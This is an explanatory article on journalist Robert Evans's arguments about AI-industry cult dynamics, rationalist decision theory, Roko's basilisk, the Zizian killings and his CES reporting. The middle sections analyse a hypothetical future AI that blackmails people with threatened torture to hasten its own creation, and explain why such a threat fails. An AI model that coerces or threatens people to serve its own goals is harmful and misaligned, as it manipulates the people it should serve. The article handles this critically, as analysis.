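# Robert Evans on rationalists, Roko's basilisk and the AI industry

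## Who Robert Evans is, and the ideas he criticises

Robert Evans is an American journalist and podcast host, best known for *Behind the Bastards*, a comedy show about the worst people in history. Since 2024 he has argued that parts of the AI industry behave like a cult. He has also argued that ideas from the rationalists, the community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his website LessWrong, helped produce the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths. Both arguments rely on a theory of how cults work, and the second also relies on some unusual decision theory and a 2010 thought experiment called Roko's basilisk. Evans explains these ideas quickly and with jokes, for a general audience, so readers need some knowledge of the originals to judge his version.

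### From Cracked to Cool Zone Media

Evans worked from 2009 to 2017 at Cracked, a humour website, where he became an editorial manager and ran the team behind its "personal experience" articles, some of which covered sex slavery and post-traumatic stress. In *Buy Boltcutters!*, a 2022 profile in Strange Matters, he recalls that people first took him seriously as a journalist after he spent a weekend reading about a thousand pages of Islamic State propaganda and wrote up what he had learned.

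From 2018 to 2021, Evans reported on online extremism for Bellingcat, an investigative outlet that works largely from public material such as social media posts. After a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Evans argued in an article that much of the killer's manifesto was meant to bait reporters into repeating its forum in-jokes and false trails. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, told Strange Matters that the article seemed to do a lot to keep the mainstream press from falling for it. Evans later took much the same approach to the rationalists, reading a great deal of what they had written for each other.

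*Behind the Bastards* started in 2018. *It Could Happen Here* followed in 2019 as a short series on how a second American civil war might begin, and since 2021 it has been a daily show about current events. In August 2021 the broadcaster iHeartMedia announced Cool Zone Media, a podcast network with Evans as head of content. *Behind the Bastards* has also streamed on Netflix since January 2026.

Evans is an anarchist and an open antifascist, and he doesn't claim to be neutral. He told Strange Matters, "I see journalism as a kind of activism."

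### How an episode works

For each episode, Evans researches and writes a script of many thousands of words, then reads it aloud to a guest, usually a comedian. The guest reacts, jokes and digresses, and Evans goes along for a while before returning to the script. This format is good at keeping people listening to an hour of difficult material but poor at catching mistakes, because the guest is hearing the evidence for the first time and can do little except respond to it.

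Some of the resulting slips are trivial. In *Part One* (2024), the first episode of Behind the Bastards' two-part series on AI as a cult, Evans notices that he has been mispronouncing the name of the investor Marc Andreessen and calls himself "a hack and a fraud". His handling of the philosopher Nick Land, an influence on people who want AI developed as fast as possible, matters more. Evans quotes Land directly on race, but decides that his prose is too dense for "an entertainment podcast" and explains his theory of markets and machines through two summaries, one by a fan and a more vivid one by a critic who dislikes Land.

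Evans's tone can also make it hard to tell how seriously he means a comparison, since the same line can be both a punchline and a serious claim. He sometimes clarifies this. When he likens the fervour around AI to Scientology, he adds that he means it literally, and elsewhere in the episode he admits that one of his parallels is not very direct. Clips and short summaries tend to leave out such remarks.

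Listeners can check Evans's claims. He published a condensed version of the AI argument as an essay in Rolling Stone, and the source list for Behind the Bastards' *Part One* includes the magazine articles and manifestos he drew on. It is unclear how many listeners check. Strange Matters quotes a fan who was uneasy that he had changed his politics under the influence of someone "who I never personally fact check".

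### Cults and cult dynamics

Evans relies mainly on a distinction between cults and what he calls cult dynamics, which are habits such as private jargon and intense bonding. Many harmless groups, including fan communities, have these habits. A cult is an organisation that harms people by exploiting them. According to a machine-made summary of Behind the Bastards' *CZM Rewind* (2025), a repeat of the first two Zizian episodes, cult leaders often search existing subcultures for members who feel isolated, because they are the most open to an offer of closeness.

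The distinction is sensible because it lets Evans say that a community has worrying habits without accusing everyone in it of belonging to a cult. In the Zizian series, he says explicitly that the rationalists as a whole are not a cult. But the distinction also limits what he can prove, because if ordinary fandoms have cult dynamics, finding them on a blog or in a company doesn't tell us much. It is harder to show that somebody is exploiting those dynamics, and at whose expense.

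Evans is not always consistent in how he uses the word "cult". The January 2024 episode is titled "Tech Bros Have Built A Cult Around AI", and he begins from the premise that much of the fandom around AI has more or less become one. By the end, he describes the Rolling Stone essay as an argument about the fandom's "cult dynamics", a much weaker claim that is easier to defend. The description of *Part Two* of a later Behind the Bastards series on chatbots uses the term more broadly, for what happens in the minds of some vulnerable users, where there may be no group at all.

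Evans draws on Robert Lifton, who studied what he called thought reform, for the psychology. Lifton was a psychiatrist, as *Cults of our Hegemony*, an essay on political cults, correctly says, though Evans introduces him as a psychologist. Evans borrows the idea of "voluntary self-surrender", which means handing over one's choices to a leader or a system. His example is the Finders, an American group whose leader, Marion Pettie, gave his followers instructions as if in a game, such as to take a job in a certain city, or to follow a stranger for a year and keep notes. Many of the Finders had Ivy League degrees and one owned an oil company. Evans argues that such people were not stupid. They got a sense of purpose and no longer had to decide what to do with their lives.

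Evans says he found much of this in a 2021 New Yorker article by Zoe Heller about what makes a cult a cult. Heller asks whether QAnon, a conspiracy movement with no clear leader or geographical centre, counts as one. Evans thinks it does, which matters for his case about AI because AI has no single guru either. In the passages Evans reads out, Heller reports Lifton's view that everyone has the capacity for this kind of surrender, and that early confusion or dislocation, or unusually intense control within the family, makes people more likely to want it.

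That last point explains how clever engineers might succumb, but it also means that almost any enthusiastic crowd will contain people who seem susceptible. Lifton himself pays more attention to what the group does. He describes "milieu control", which can become intense enough to give a member something like a second self, and manipulation that leaders plan so carefully that it feels spontaneous to its targets. Self-surrender describes only the follower's side of the relationship, so showing that a movement is a cult also requires evidence about the leaders' side.

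### The rationalists and their neighbours

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a community blog about better reasoning. He was already preoccupied with how to give safe goals to machines that might surpass people in intelligence, and how to be confident about the way they would reason. This problem has stayed central to the community's interests. Anyone with a few approval points from other users could publish on the site, so a post was never a statement of the community's beliefs.

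The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) brought the same interest in reasoning to in-person workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its director, Anna Salamon, has used language close to Evans's own. The encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk* quotes her describing the Zizians' belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone as "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

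Effective altruism, or EA, is a separate movement with many of the same people in it. Its members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some fund mosquito nets in countries with malaria. Others concluded that protecting the very long future would do the most good, and some of them went on to work on the risks of AI.

Yudkowsky's interest in decision theory was practical. He argued that if we don't properly understand what it is to decide well, we risk building machines whose behaviour we can't predict.

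### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem was the puzzle that drew most attention. A player faces two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. Before the game, a predictor with a good record forecast the choice. It put the million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

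Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Someone who takes only the closed box finds the million nine times in ten, for an average of $900,000. Someone who takes both boxes finds the closed one empty nine times in ten and leaves with $1,000. The other time they get $1,001,000, so their average is $101,000.

| Choice | If the closed box is full | If it is empty | Average with a 90% predictor |
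|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

With these sums, taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theorists take both boxes anyway. They think a rational agent should judge a choice by what it will cause, and the player's choice can't change what is in the closed box because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. Either way, as the two middle columns show, taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more. Causal theorists accept that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but reply that the predictor is rewarding people for being a certain sort of person, and that the reward is already settled by the time anyone chooses.

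Yudkowsky thought something was wrong with a theory that reliably leaves its followers poorer. Under his alternative, timeless decision theory, an agent should choose as if deciding the output of its own reasoning wherever anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. The predictor had to model the player's thinking to forecast it. If that thinking ends in "closed box only", the model probably ended there too, and the million is in the box. The choice can match the earlier prediction without affecting it, just as two calculators of the same make both show 56 for seven times eight without affecting each other.

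The prisoner's dilemma shows the contrast between causal and timeless decision theory more clearly. *Roko's basilisk*, an entry on LessWrong's sister site the Alignment Forum, describes a version in which two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. If the players are exact copies of each other, causal decision theorists reason that defecting pays better whatever the copy does, so both defect and get $1 each. Timeless agents see that the copies are bound to choose alike, so they cooperate and get $10 each. Between agents who are not copies, timeless decision theory guarantees cooperation only if both follow it and both know that they do.

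Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was unfinished. *So You Want to Save the World*, a survey of open problems in AI safety, says that Newcomb's problem causes trouble for the standard decision theories and that Yudkowsky's proposal seems better, but it lists a timeless theory "with the bugs worked out" among the things still to be developed.

### What Roko posted

According to Shapira in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, Roko Mijic had been active in the LessWrong and AI safety community since 2008. In July 2010 he posted the idea now known as Roko's basilisk. He was criticising another of Yudkowsky's proposals, that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had grown morally. Roko suggested that such an AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks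 to humanity's survival and failed to give all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would raise donations in the present, so the good AI would be more likely to arrive and many people would be better off. Roko granted that this was unjust, but he thought it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

He also thought that the AI would single out people who had considered this argument, because they were best placed to simulate the AI's reasoning. The idea supposedly endangered anyone who came across it, so it was later named after the basilisk, which kills with a glance.

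Popular retellings usually omit that the AI in Roko's post is benevolent and that he concluded nobody should build an AI of this kind. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, for years the main public source on the affair, begins its account of the thought experiment with an all-powerful AI that might punish those who didn't help to create it. According to the Alignment Forum entry, RationalWiki's editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme.

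### Why the threat fails

The obvious objection is that punishment would be pointless. Once the AI exists, people have either donated or they haven't, and punishing them would use up resources without changing that. A causal decision theorist can dismiss the threat for this reason alone.

Timeless decision theory makes that reply less secure, which is why the idea appeared on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum entry explains the logic with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, an AI that will exist later. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist and knows his exact source code, she can work out whether he will punish her for refusing to help him. This is in effect Newcomb's problem, with the AI as the player and the human as the predictor. For Bob, punishing Alice would be like leaving the $1,000 on the table, a sacrifice that looks senseless at the time but benefits the player because the predictor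 foresaw it.

A policy of punishing people who refuse to help is worth having for the AI only if *d* × *g* is greater than *c*. Here *g* is what the AI gains if a person helps, and *c* is the policy's expected loss, which is the loss from carrying out one punishment multiplied by the chance that the person refuses despite the threat. The third quantity, *d*, is the chance that the person helps if the AI really will punish refusal, minus the chance that they help if it won't. It measures how closely the person's behaviour tracks what the AI will actually do. A frightened person who can't tell a sincere threat from a bluff behaves the same way in both cases, so *d* is zero, and the AI does best by benefiting from the fear without ever punishing anyone.

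Yudkowsky gave a similar answer on Reddit in 2014. He argued that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe in the threat without its having to carry it out. To rule that out, a human would need a detailed and reliable understanding of a machine that doesn't yet exist, and as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth had that understanding or could get it by trying. So The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* compares the person exposed to the basilisk with Newcomb's player but wrongly makes everything depend on whether that person believes in the basilisk, because somebody could believe in it completely and still give the AI no reason to carry out its threat.

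Refusing to be blackmailed also works. If Alice would ignore the threat no matter what, *d* is zero again and Bob has nothing to gain. From the start, Yudkowsky recommended accepting mutually beneficial deals with distant agents and ignoring their threats, though he admitted in 2010 that he couldn't yet formally prove that his theory supported this policy. The reply about missing knowledge is stronger because it doesn't depend on a finished decision theory.

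### The deletion and what came after

Yudkowsky first responded with a furious comment, partly in capital letters, in which he called Roko an idiot. He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the subject from the site. He said the post could give people "horrible nightmares", and that thinking about blackmailers in enough detail might give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. He was treating the post as an infohazard, information that can do harm merely because people know it or pass it on. But he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew the necessary details, and wrote that he wasn't sure he knew them himself.

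His later account is more apologetic. He wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet. He said he had never thought Roko's particular scenario was right, but he worried that one of the many similar scenarios might work.

Yudkowsky gave this account years later, and people tend to remember their own outbursts charitably. It fits most of his 2010 comment, including the doubts about the missing details, but in that comment he also warned that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do "extremely evil things". Critics were right if they concluded that Yudkowsky took some version of the danger seriously, but went well beyond what he wrote if they concluded that he, or LessWrong in general, believed in the basilisk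 as Roko described it.

The ban lasted several years and made matters worse by drawing attention to the basilisk and preventing people who had rejected Roko's argument from explaining why on the site where he had made it. In 2014 the online magazine Slate ran an article by David Auerbach that called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time and said that at least some LessWrong members accepted everything it required. According to the Alignment Forum entry, neither Slate nor anyone else had produced evidence of this apart from the ban itself. The entry comes from the community under criticism, so its judgement of its own members deserves some caution, though it quotes Roko and Yudkowsky at length. It also quotes Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, as saying that "only a few" members took the basilisk very seriously.

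Yudkowsky wrote of the basilisk in 2014 that, so far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it". He was surely right if that means becoming the target of a real future AI. But the idea did frighten a few people, and the fear began before the ban. Roko's post mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had worried about the idea so much that they had terrible nightmares.

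## How Evans links rationalist ideas to the Zizian killings

The basilisk also frightened Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. In March 2025 Evans devoted a four-part series of *Behind the Bastards* to her and her associates, whom outsiders call the Zizians. He argues that ideas and habits she encountered among the rationalists helped make her a cult leader, and that this led to the killings. Police had arrested LaSota the month before, so Evans relied on early allegations, and the criminal cases have progressed since.

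### The case in December 2026

| Who died | What the authorities allege | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | She and other tenants attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California, and he shot her | Two other tenants, Dao and Leatham, face murder charges, with a trial due in January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | At least two people entered their Pennsylvania home, where the couple were shot | Their daughter Michelle faces murder charges and denies involvement |
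| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder stabbed him to stop him testifying about the 2022 attack | Snyder faces a murder charge |
| David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, January 2025 | Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Bauckholt, a Zizian, died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont | Teresa Youngblut, who was driving, has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty |

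No court has convicted anyone of any of these killings. Two of the six people who died, Borhanian and Bauckholt, belonged to the group themselves, so "six deaths" does not mean six murders by Zizians. Prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with Borhanian's murder under a California rule that can make people liable for a death their own crime provokes.

Courthouse News noted in 2025 that LaSota had not been charged with any of the killings. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) lists the Maryland charges against her, which concern trespassing, drugs and guns and include a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she will represent herself in the federal case. Her lawyers have said that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that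 she and her friends formed a cult.

The Vermont case is moving slowly. At its first hearing in over a year, in September 2026, the judge complained about the pace at which the two sides were sharing evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Youngblut's lawyer disputes the official account of the stop. He says that agents had been watching the pair for days and that one of them told Maland to find a pretext to pull the car over (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). That wouldn't by itself excuse a shooting, but it makes it harder to treat the encounter as a simple case of Zizians starting a fight.

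### A duty to save the world

Evans starts with a community whose members believe they have to save the world. LaSota came to the Bay Area because she shared that belief. She also read LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long serial by Yudkowsky in which Harry grows up with an adoptive father who is a scientist and runs experiments on magic himself.

Evans makes a running joke of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He called the first episode "How Harry Potter Fanfic Inspired a Death Cult", and the last is billed as explaining "Exactly How Harry Potter Fanfic Killed A Border Patrol Agent". The joke makes Yudkowsky look ridiculous as a thinker by reducing him to a writer of fan fiction, but it is less useful as an explanation of the killings. Plenty of people read the serial and carried on with their ordinary lives, and LaSota took the name Ziz from a character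 in a different web serial, *Worm*.

Yudkowsky's Harry believes in what he calls heroic responsibility, which means that a person who takes on a problem is answerable for how it turns out, even if they follow the rules or tell a teacher. The Zizians took up this idea. It is a fairly good motto for an engineer checking a bridge, but if someone thinks that all future life is at stake and that the responsible institutions have failed, it removes most of the usual reasons to stop.

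This link explains how the stakes came to feel unlimited, but not why so few of the people who felt that way became dangerous. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan addressed a version of that question in a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk on why the community had produced several cult-like groups. Brennan was not responding to Evans, but partly agrees with him. Brennan thinks that Yudkowsky, in his early essays, seems to promise readers that they can learn to think far better than other people and join the few who will shape the future, which attracts people who badly want this to be true. Brennan also finds that isolation and long hours spent analyzing one another's psychology caused much of the harm in these groups. If so, the belief about saving the world is a background condition, and the way the groups lived matters at least as much.

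### Decision theory as a reason to escalate

The most unusual link Evans draws between rationalist ideas and the killings is Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. LaSota and her associates took it to require unbending resistance to blackmail and to much else that they considered wrong, which Evans presents as a duty to escalate. The reasoning is roughly that people will put pressure on someone they expect to give in, but will leave alone someone they expect to always fight back, whatever the consequences. A person should therefore never back down, even where backing down looks sensible, because they are choosing a policy for every conflict at once.

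A LessWrong commenter objected that the Zizians had misread the theory. The commenter is right, whatever one thinks of Evans's series, and the Zizian reading has at least three errors.

Ignoring a threat is different from attacking the person who makes it. Yudkowsky recommended refusing to pay blackmailers, which usually means doing nothing. When Snyder dictated a letter to him from jail, Yudkowsky declined to read it and said, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." His refusal followed much the same logic of not rewarding behaviour one wants less of, and it hurt nobody.

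Under this reading, ordinary demands also count as blackmail. Lind had let the group live on his land and sued them after he said they stopped paying rent. A landlord who asks for the agreed rent is asking the tenants to keep a bargain that benefits both parties, and timeless decision theory is supposed to make such bargains easier to keep.

Finally, a policy of retaliation, like the basilisk's threat, works only if other people know about it in advance. Lind had no reason to study his tenants' views on decision theory. During the rent dispute, one of them allegedly pulled a knife on him, and he responded by carrying a pistol. If this was meant as deterrence, it failed, and Lind later shot Borhanian dead.

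This defeats the claim that timeless decision theory recommends violence. Evans's causal claim can survive it, because people often act on bad readings of a theory, and the theory can then contribute to a disaster its author would have forbidden. To support that claim, he would need evidence that the Zizians fought *because* of the theory, rather than using it to justify fights they already wanted. The 2022 attack and the killing of Lind fit a policy of escalation very well, but they also fit more familiar motives. The attackers may have wanted to avoid eviction, and prosecutors allege that Lind was killed to silence him as a witness.

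### The basilisk as hell

Evans compares the basilisk's effect on LaSota to the fear of hell, and her blog gives the comparison considerable support. She wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe to demoralise her if she kept trying to save the world. She added that her deliberate reasoning had a sound answer to this but her gut did not. Many people who have left a strict church similarly say they still feared hell years after they stopped finding the argument for it convincing.

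Her version is nearly the reverse of Roko's, though. Instead of a benevolent AI that punishes people for doing too little, LaSota imagined malevolent ones that would punish her for doing good. Obeying Roko's threat would mean donating more money, while obeying hers would mean giving up on saving the world. LaSota did neither, so the fear can't have driven her later conduct directly. It may have worked indirectly, by persuading her that she was one of very few people willing to accept endless torture for the sake of others. Someone who believes that about herself may not take much notice when other people call her dangerous. But this is a guess about her psychology, and the link it proposes is less direct than the comparison with hell suggests.

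Yudkowsky's rejection of Roko's argument is evidence against the accusation that rationalist leaders taught the basilisk as doctrine, but not against the accusation that LaSota picked up a terrifying idea from their forum. An idea can frighten a reader whether or not the site's founder believes it. A comic retelling can easily confuse these two accusations, and only the second has much evidence behind it.

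Second-hand accounts of the series also credit Evans with the claim that "infohazard" originated with the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction website, and not with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The site does use the word, and some rationalists may well have first met it there. But Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* defined the term and sorted such hazards into types, and Yudkowsky used the same phrase when he looked back on the Roko affair. If Evans meant that the concept reached the rationalists only through horror fiction, he was wrong.

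The other reported claim is that the basilisk derives from Harlan Ellison's 1967 story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, in which a supercomputer wipes out all of humanity except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. The two are obviously similar, and the story may have made Roko's idea easier to picture. But Ellison's machine tortures people out of hatred for the species that made it and has nothing to gain, whereas the threat from Roko's AI is supposed to serve a purpose. Calling the basilisk borrowed science fiction makes it sound sillier and leaves out that purpose, which is what worried people on LessWrong.

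### The workshops

Evans turns from rationalist ideas to how people treated each other at CFAR's workshops. He says one workshop was "almost exactly the same as a Synanon meeting". Synanon was a Californian drug rehabilitation programme, founded in 1958, that became a violent cult. Its central practice was the Game, a group session in which members took turns attacking one another's faults, often by shouting. In 1978, two members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of a lawyer who had sued the organisation.

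Evans concedes that CFAR's "hamming circles" were milder than the Game. They are named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. In a circle, a few participants take turns discussing the biggest problem in their own lives while the others try to help. As in the Game, near-strangers expose something painful in front of a group, which can bond them very fast. But hamming circles lack the Game's sustained abuse. Synanon was also so hard to resist because its members lived inside the organisation and depended on it, which isn't part of a hamming circle. "Almost exactly the same" is therefore much too strong, and Evans's own qualification is closer to the truth.

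The milder claim has support from within effective altruism. One organiser, writing in response to the series, had long argued against holding exercises of this sort at the movement's events, because they quickly make strangers feel close and can touch on matters that belong with a professional therapist. The organiser also thought the series was about as fair as anyone could hope for from an outsider, because Evans had read much of the original material, treated effective altruism as a separate but overlapping community, and distinguished between being a cult and being fertile ground for one. This is one listener's opinion, but it carries more weight because an organiser has reason to defend the movement.

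Evans puts particular weight on LaSota being told around this time that she might be "net negative", meaning that her efforts to save the world might on balance make things worse. This could badly hurt someone who had built her life around preventing the end of humanity, because it implied that the world might be safer without her involvement. However, the account comes from LaSota, who later became a bitter enemy of the people she was describing, and a frank answer to a question about someone's prospects is different from a technique for breaking them down.

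CFAR's later treatment of LaSota also fits poorly with the comparison to a cult. Its director, Anna Salamon, tried to keep LaSota out of a later fellowship because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota at all, whereas Synanon punished people for leaving. Critics can fairly say that CFAR acted too slowly, and perhaps that excluding LaSota left her freer to build a community of her own.

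### The break with ordinary morality

LaSota had by then developed a psychology that owed little to Yudkowsky. She taught that the two hemispheres of the brain can have different genders and different values, so one person might be part good and part evil. She called herself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*, and often wore a black cape. The group practiced "debucketing", which was supposed to free people from social constraints so they could pursue their moral ideals. They also tried to put one half of the brain to sleep at a time, and in practice went without sleep.

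Evans's theory of cults fits the Zizians best. His test for a cult is exploitation, and the evidence of it is much stronger for them than for the rationalists. A CFAR employee said that LaSota sought out clever, often autistic trans women who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated". The group's practice of sleep deprivation also makes people easier to influence, whatever theory justifies it. One associate died by suicide in 2018, and an anonymous rationalist blamed the sleep practice. LaSota replied on her blog that the associate had done it incorrectly. The witnesses are mostly her opponents, and she denies leading a cult, but their accounts concern what a leader did to her followers, and the case against the wider community mostly lacks such evidence.

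It also weakens the link between LessWrong and the killings, which Evans's argument depends on. The further LaSota's teaching moved from LessWrong, the less we can learn about LessWrong from the consequences of that teaching. It is partly true that the rationalists taught her to follow strange arguments wherever they led, but that habit doesn't determine which arguments a person will meet or invent.

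### From the break to the killings

In 2019 LaSota, Borhanian and two others protested in robes and masks at a CFAR retreat in Sonoma County. An emergency caller led police to believe, wrongly, that the protesters were armed. Because of this, and because children were staying at the site, police arrived in force and arrested all four. The protesters accused CFAR's staff of setting the police on them. They also sued the county, alleging mistreatment in custody that included excessive force and mockery for being transgender, but a court dismissed the suit. One of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges in 2026 and reports having broken with the group before the attack on Lind.

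Grievance built up over these years is a competing explanation for what followed, and it depends much less on philosophy. Open Vallejo's *how a california math genius spiraled into zizian ideology and violence* (2025) uses nearly 1,000 pages of court records to describe five years of chaos and delay in Leatham's two criminal cases. At one hearing she chanted that the proceedings were "a show trial to coordinate the genocide of transgender people", a claim about persecution that doesn't mention AI or decision theory.

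Some people blame the group's radical veganism and anarchism rather than rationalism. That explanation has the same weakness as Evans's, because vegans and anarchists, like rationalists, vastly outnumber Zizians, and almost none of them kill anyone. The Zizians regarded eating meat as a grave moral crime, which would make nearly everyone they met complicit in an atrocity, and one of LaSota's complaints against CFAR was that it ignored animals. Anarchism might help explain hostility towards a landlord and a border agent. Evans is an anarchist himself, so a listener could reasonably wonder whether he sees the danger in other people's ideas more easily than in his own.

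None of the dead was an AI researcher or a butcher, and if prosecutors are right about all of these deaths, the victims had come into conflict with the group or its members. Lind was in a dispute with his tenants and was due to testify against them. Maland had pulled over a car. Prosecutors say that Michelle Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year, and that her mother texted her to apologise for the rift a few hours before the shooting. Zajko has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself. The pattern prosecutors describe fits Evans's account of escalation better than it fits a plan to save the world, but it would also fit a small, frightened and heavily armed group that had never heard of Yudkowsky.

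## Evans on AI hype: trade-show reporting and creative work

Evans reports on the AI industry at first hand, whereas he pieced together the Zizians' story from what other people had written. For nearly fifteen years he has attended the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), held each January in Las Vegas, where technology companies show new products and their executives discuss the future on panels. Evans covers it with Garrison Davis, a colleague on *It Could Happen Here*. They try the gadgets, attend the panels (Evans once went to six in a day) and question the speakers.

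CES is a good place to study how companies market AI but a poor place to judge its capabilities. Exhibitors want to sell devices, while the best AI models are software that people can use on devices they already own. Evans said in 2026 that new phones and laptops ran chatbots no better than old ones, so exhibitors had little to show off. A dull show floor is therefore weak evidence of how fast the models are improving.

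### The Rabbit R1

In January 2024, Evans thought the Rabbit R1 was the most revealing product. It was a $199 box with a small screen, a swivelling camera and an AI assistant that was supposed to operate apps for its owner. In the keynote, Rabbit's chief executive, Jesse Lyu, asked it for a twelve-inch pizza from Pizza Hut and said the most-ordered option would be fine. The R1 chose one with marinara sauce and regular cheese, and Lyu had to confirm the order. He also had the R1 plan a three-day trip to London.

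Evans thought a phone already did all this faster and let its owner choose the pizza. If anything, he said, his phone made it too easy to order junk food. The enthusiasm for handing over the choice disturbed him more. He argued that deciding what to do is part of the pleasure of travelling, and the wish to give up that decision reminded him of the voluntary self-surrender he sees in cults.

The pizza is weak evidence for that. Lyu picked the restaurant and the size, said he didn't mind about the rest, and approved the result, much as people do when they ask a waiter for the house special. Evans was also guessing when he said that the R1 basically pulled the first advertised result from Google. In It Could Happen Here's *The Worst AI Products Coming This Year* (2024), he limited the diagnosis to a "weird subculture" of AI enthusiasts and said it didn't apply to consumers in general. That narrower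 claim is easier to defend.

Evans was right about the R1. The first 10,000 sold out immediately, and *CES 2024 showcased AI's reach beyond browsers and smartphones*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it the show's surprise hit. But after people got to use it, Nover reported in *Who needs an AI device* that reviewers had panned both the R1 and the Humane AI Pin, the first two big gadgets of the ChatGPT era. Forrester's *rabbit’s r1 Personal AI Device (PAD)* called the experience "underwhelming" and noted that the R1 could order a pizza if its owner was willing to train it. Meyer (2024), in *You don’t need an AI assistant in a box*, made much the same argument about smartphones that Evans had made in January. TechRadar's *Rabbit r1's AI companion is the CES gadget I want to hate* suggested that the device might prove lovable, but the page later linked to an article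 about what the R1 had to do to survive now that the Humane pin was dead.

None of this supports or undermines Evans's psychological claim, because a gadget can fail for being worse than a phone whether or not its buyers wanted a machine to run their lives.

### Vague benefits and specific harms

Evans's central observation was that panel speakers were vague about AI's benefits, saying it would make companies "nimble" or more efficient, but precise about its harms. He suspected that "nimble" meant firing people, and said that nearly all the uses of AI he saw at the show were "either nonsense or incredibly vague".

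On Behind the Bastards, Evans described a panel on deepfakes that Bartley Richardson, a manager at the chipmaker Nvidia, opened by saying that everybody wanted an AI copilot, which would be "a great way to accelerate us as humans". On another panel, Nikki Pope, an Nvidia lawyer, cited internal research showing that consumers trusted brands less when the brands used AI. Evans was annoyed that nobody raised this with Richardson. Pope also warned that an AI system biased against a group could be an existential threat to that group. Alexandru Costin, a vice president at Adobe, agreed about the danger but said the biggest risk of generative AI was not using it. He said he thought "humanity will find a way to tame it to our best interest", then added, "Hopefully".

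A Google vice president told another audience that anyone not using AI was missing out. The description of *Part Two* on Behind the Bastards says that Evans "pisses off a VP at Google", and Davis recalls him angering speakers from Google and McDonald's at one panel, though such reactions are poor evidence about AI.

The most striking of the specific harms was a forecast that voice cloning alone would cause half a trillion dollars of fraud in 2024. Evans credited it on 16 January to someone from the consulting firm Deloitte, and two weeks later to Ben Colman, chief executive of Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting AI-generated media. If the forecast was Colman's, he had a commercial reason to quote a frightening number. Evans is quick to spot the sales motive behind optimistic claims about AI, but he doesn't mention one here.

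The forecast was almost certainly far too high. Half a trillion dollars is around half a percent of the world's annual output, and at $5,000 per victim it would take 100 million victims to reach it. The FBI counted about $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime of every kind in the United States in 2024. That figure leaves out other countries and the many victims who never report a fraud, but losses from voice cloning alone would have had to be about thirty times as large to match the forecast.

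Voice-cloning scams are a real danger even without the number. Evans describes a mother who answered the phone to what sounded like her kidnapped daughter. Criminals had cloned the girl's voice, and the mother nearly paid them. He also mentions that families can agree on a password as a simple precaution.

The contrast between vague benefits and specific harms is harder to interpret. People who sell a general-purpose tool often don't know what their customers will do with it, whereas a fraud specialist has one thing to describe. Evans himself named specific benefits, including live transcription and help with recognising some cancers. He also praised a telescope that uses machine learning to clean up pictures of the night sky taken through light pollution. There may have been good reasons for optimism even though the panels gave audiences bad ones.

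### Later shows

In January 2025 Evans and Davis were guests on Better Offline, a sister podcast about technology. According to its description, the episode *CES 2025* (2025) covered health data, the amount of made-up material on the show floor and how to beat generative AI "slop" (low-quality generated content).

By 2026 the industry had softened its pitch. In It Could Happen Here's *Inside Our AI Future* (2026), Evans says that speakers at about half of his panels cited figures on how little the public trusted AI. They stressed that AI would help workers and improve things people already liked, though Davis still heard that it would take the jobs of people who didn't learn to use it. Exhibitors also talked more about factories and robots. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI leaves the screen and enters the real world* (2026) describes the same shift and quotes the head of Boston Dynamics,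 a robotics company, who said "the hard stuff is useful work" in dismissing his industry's old stunt videos.

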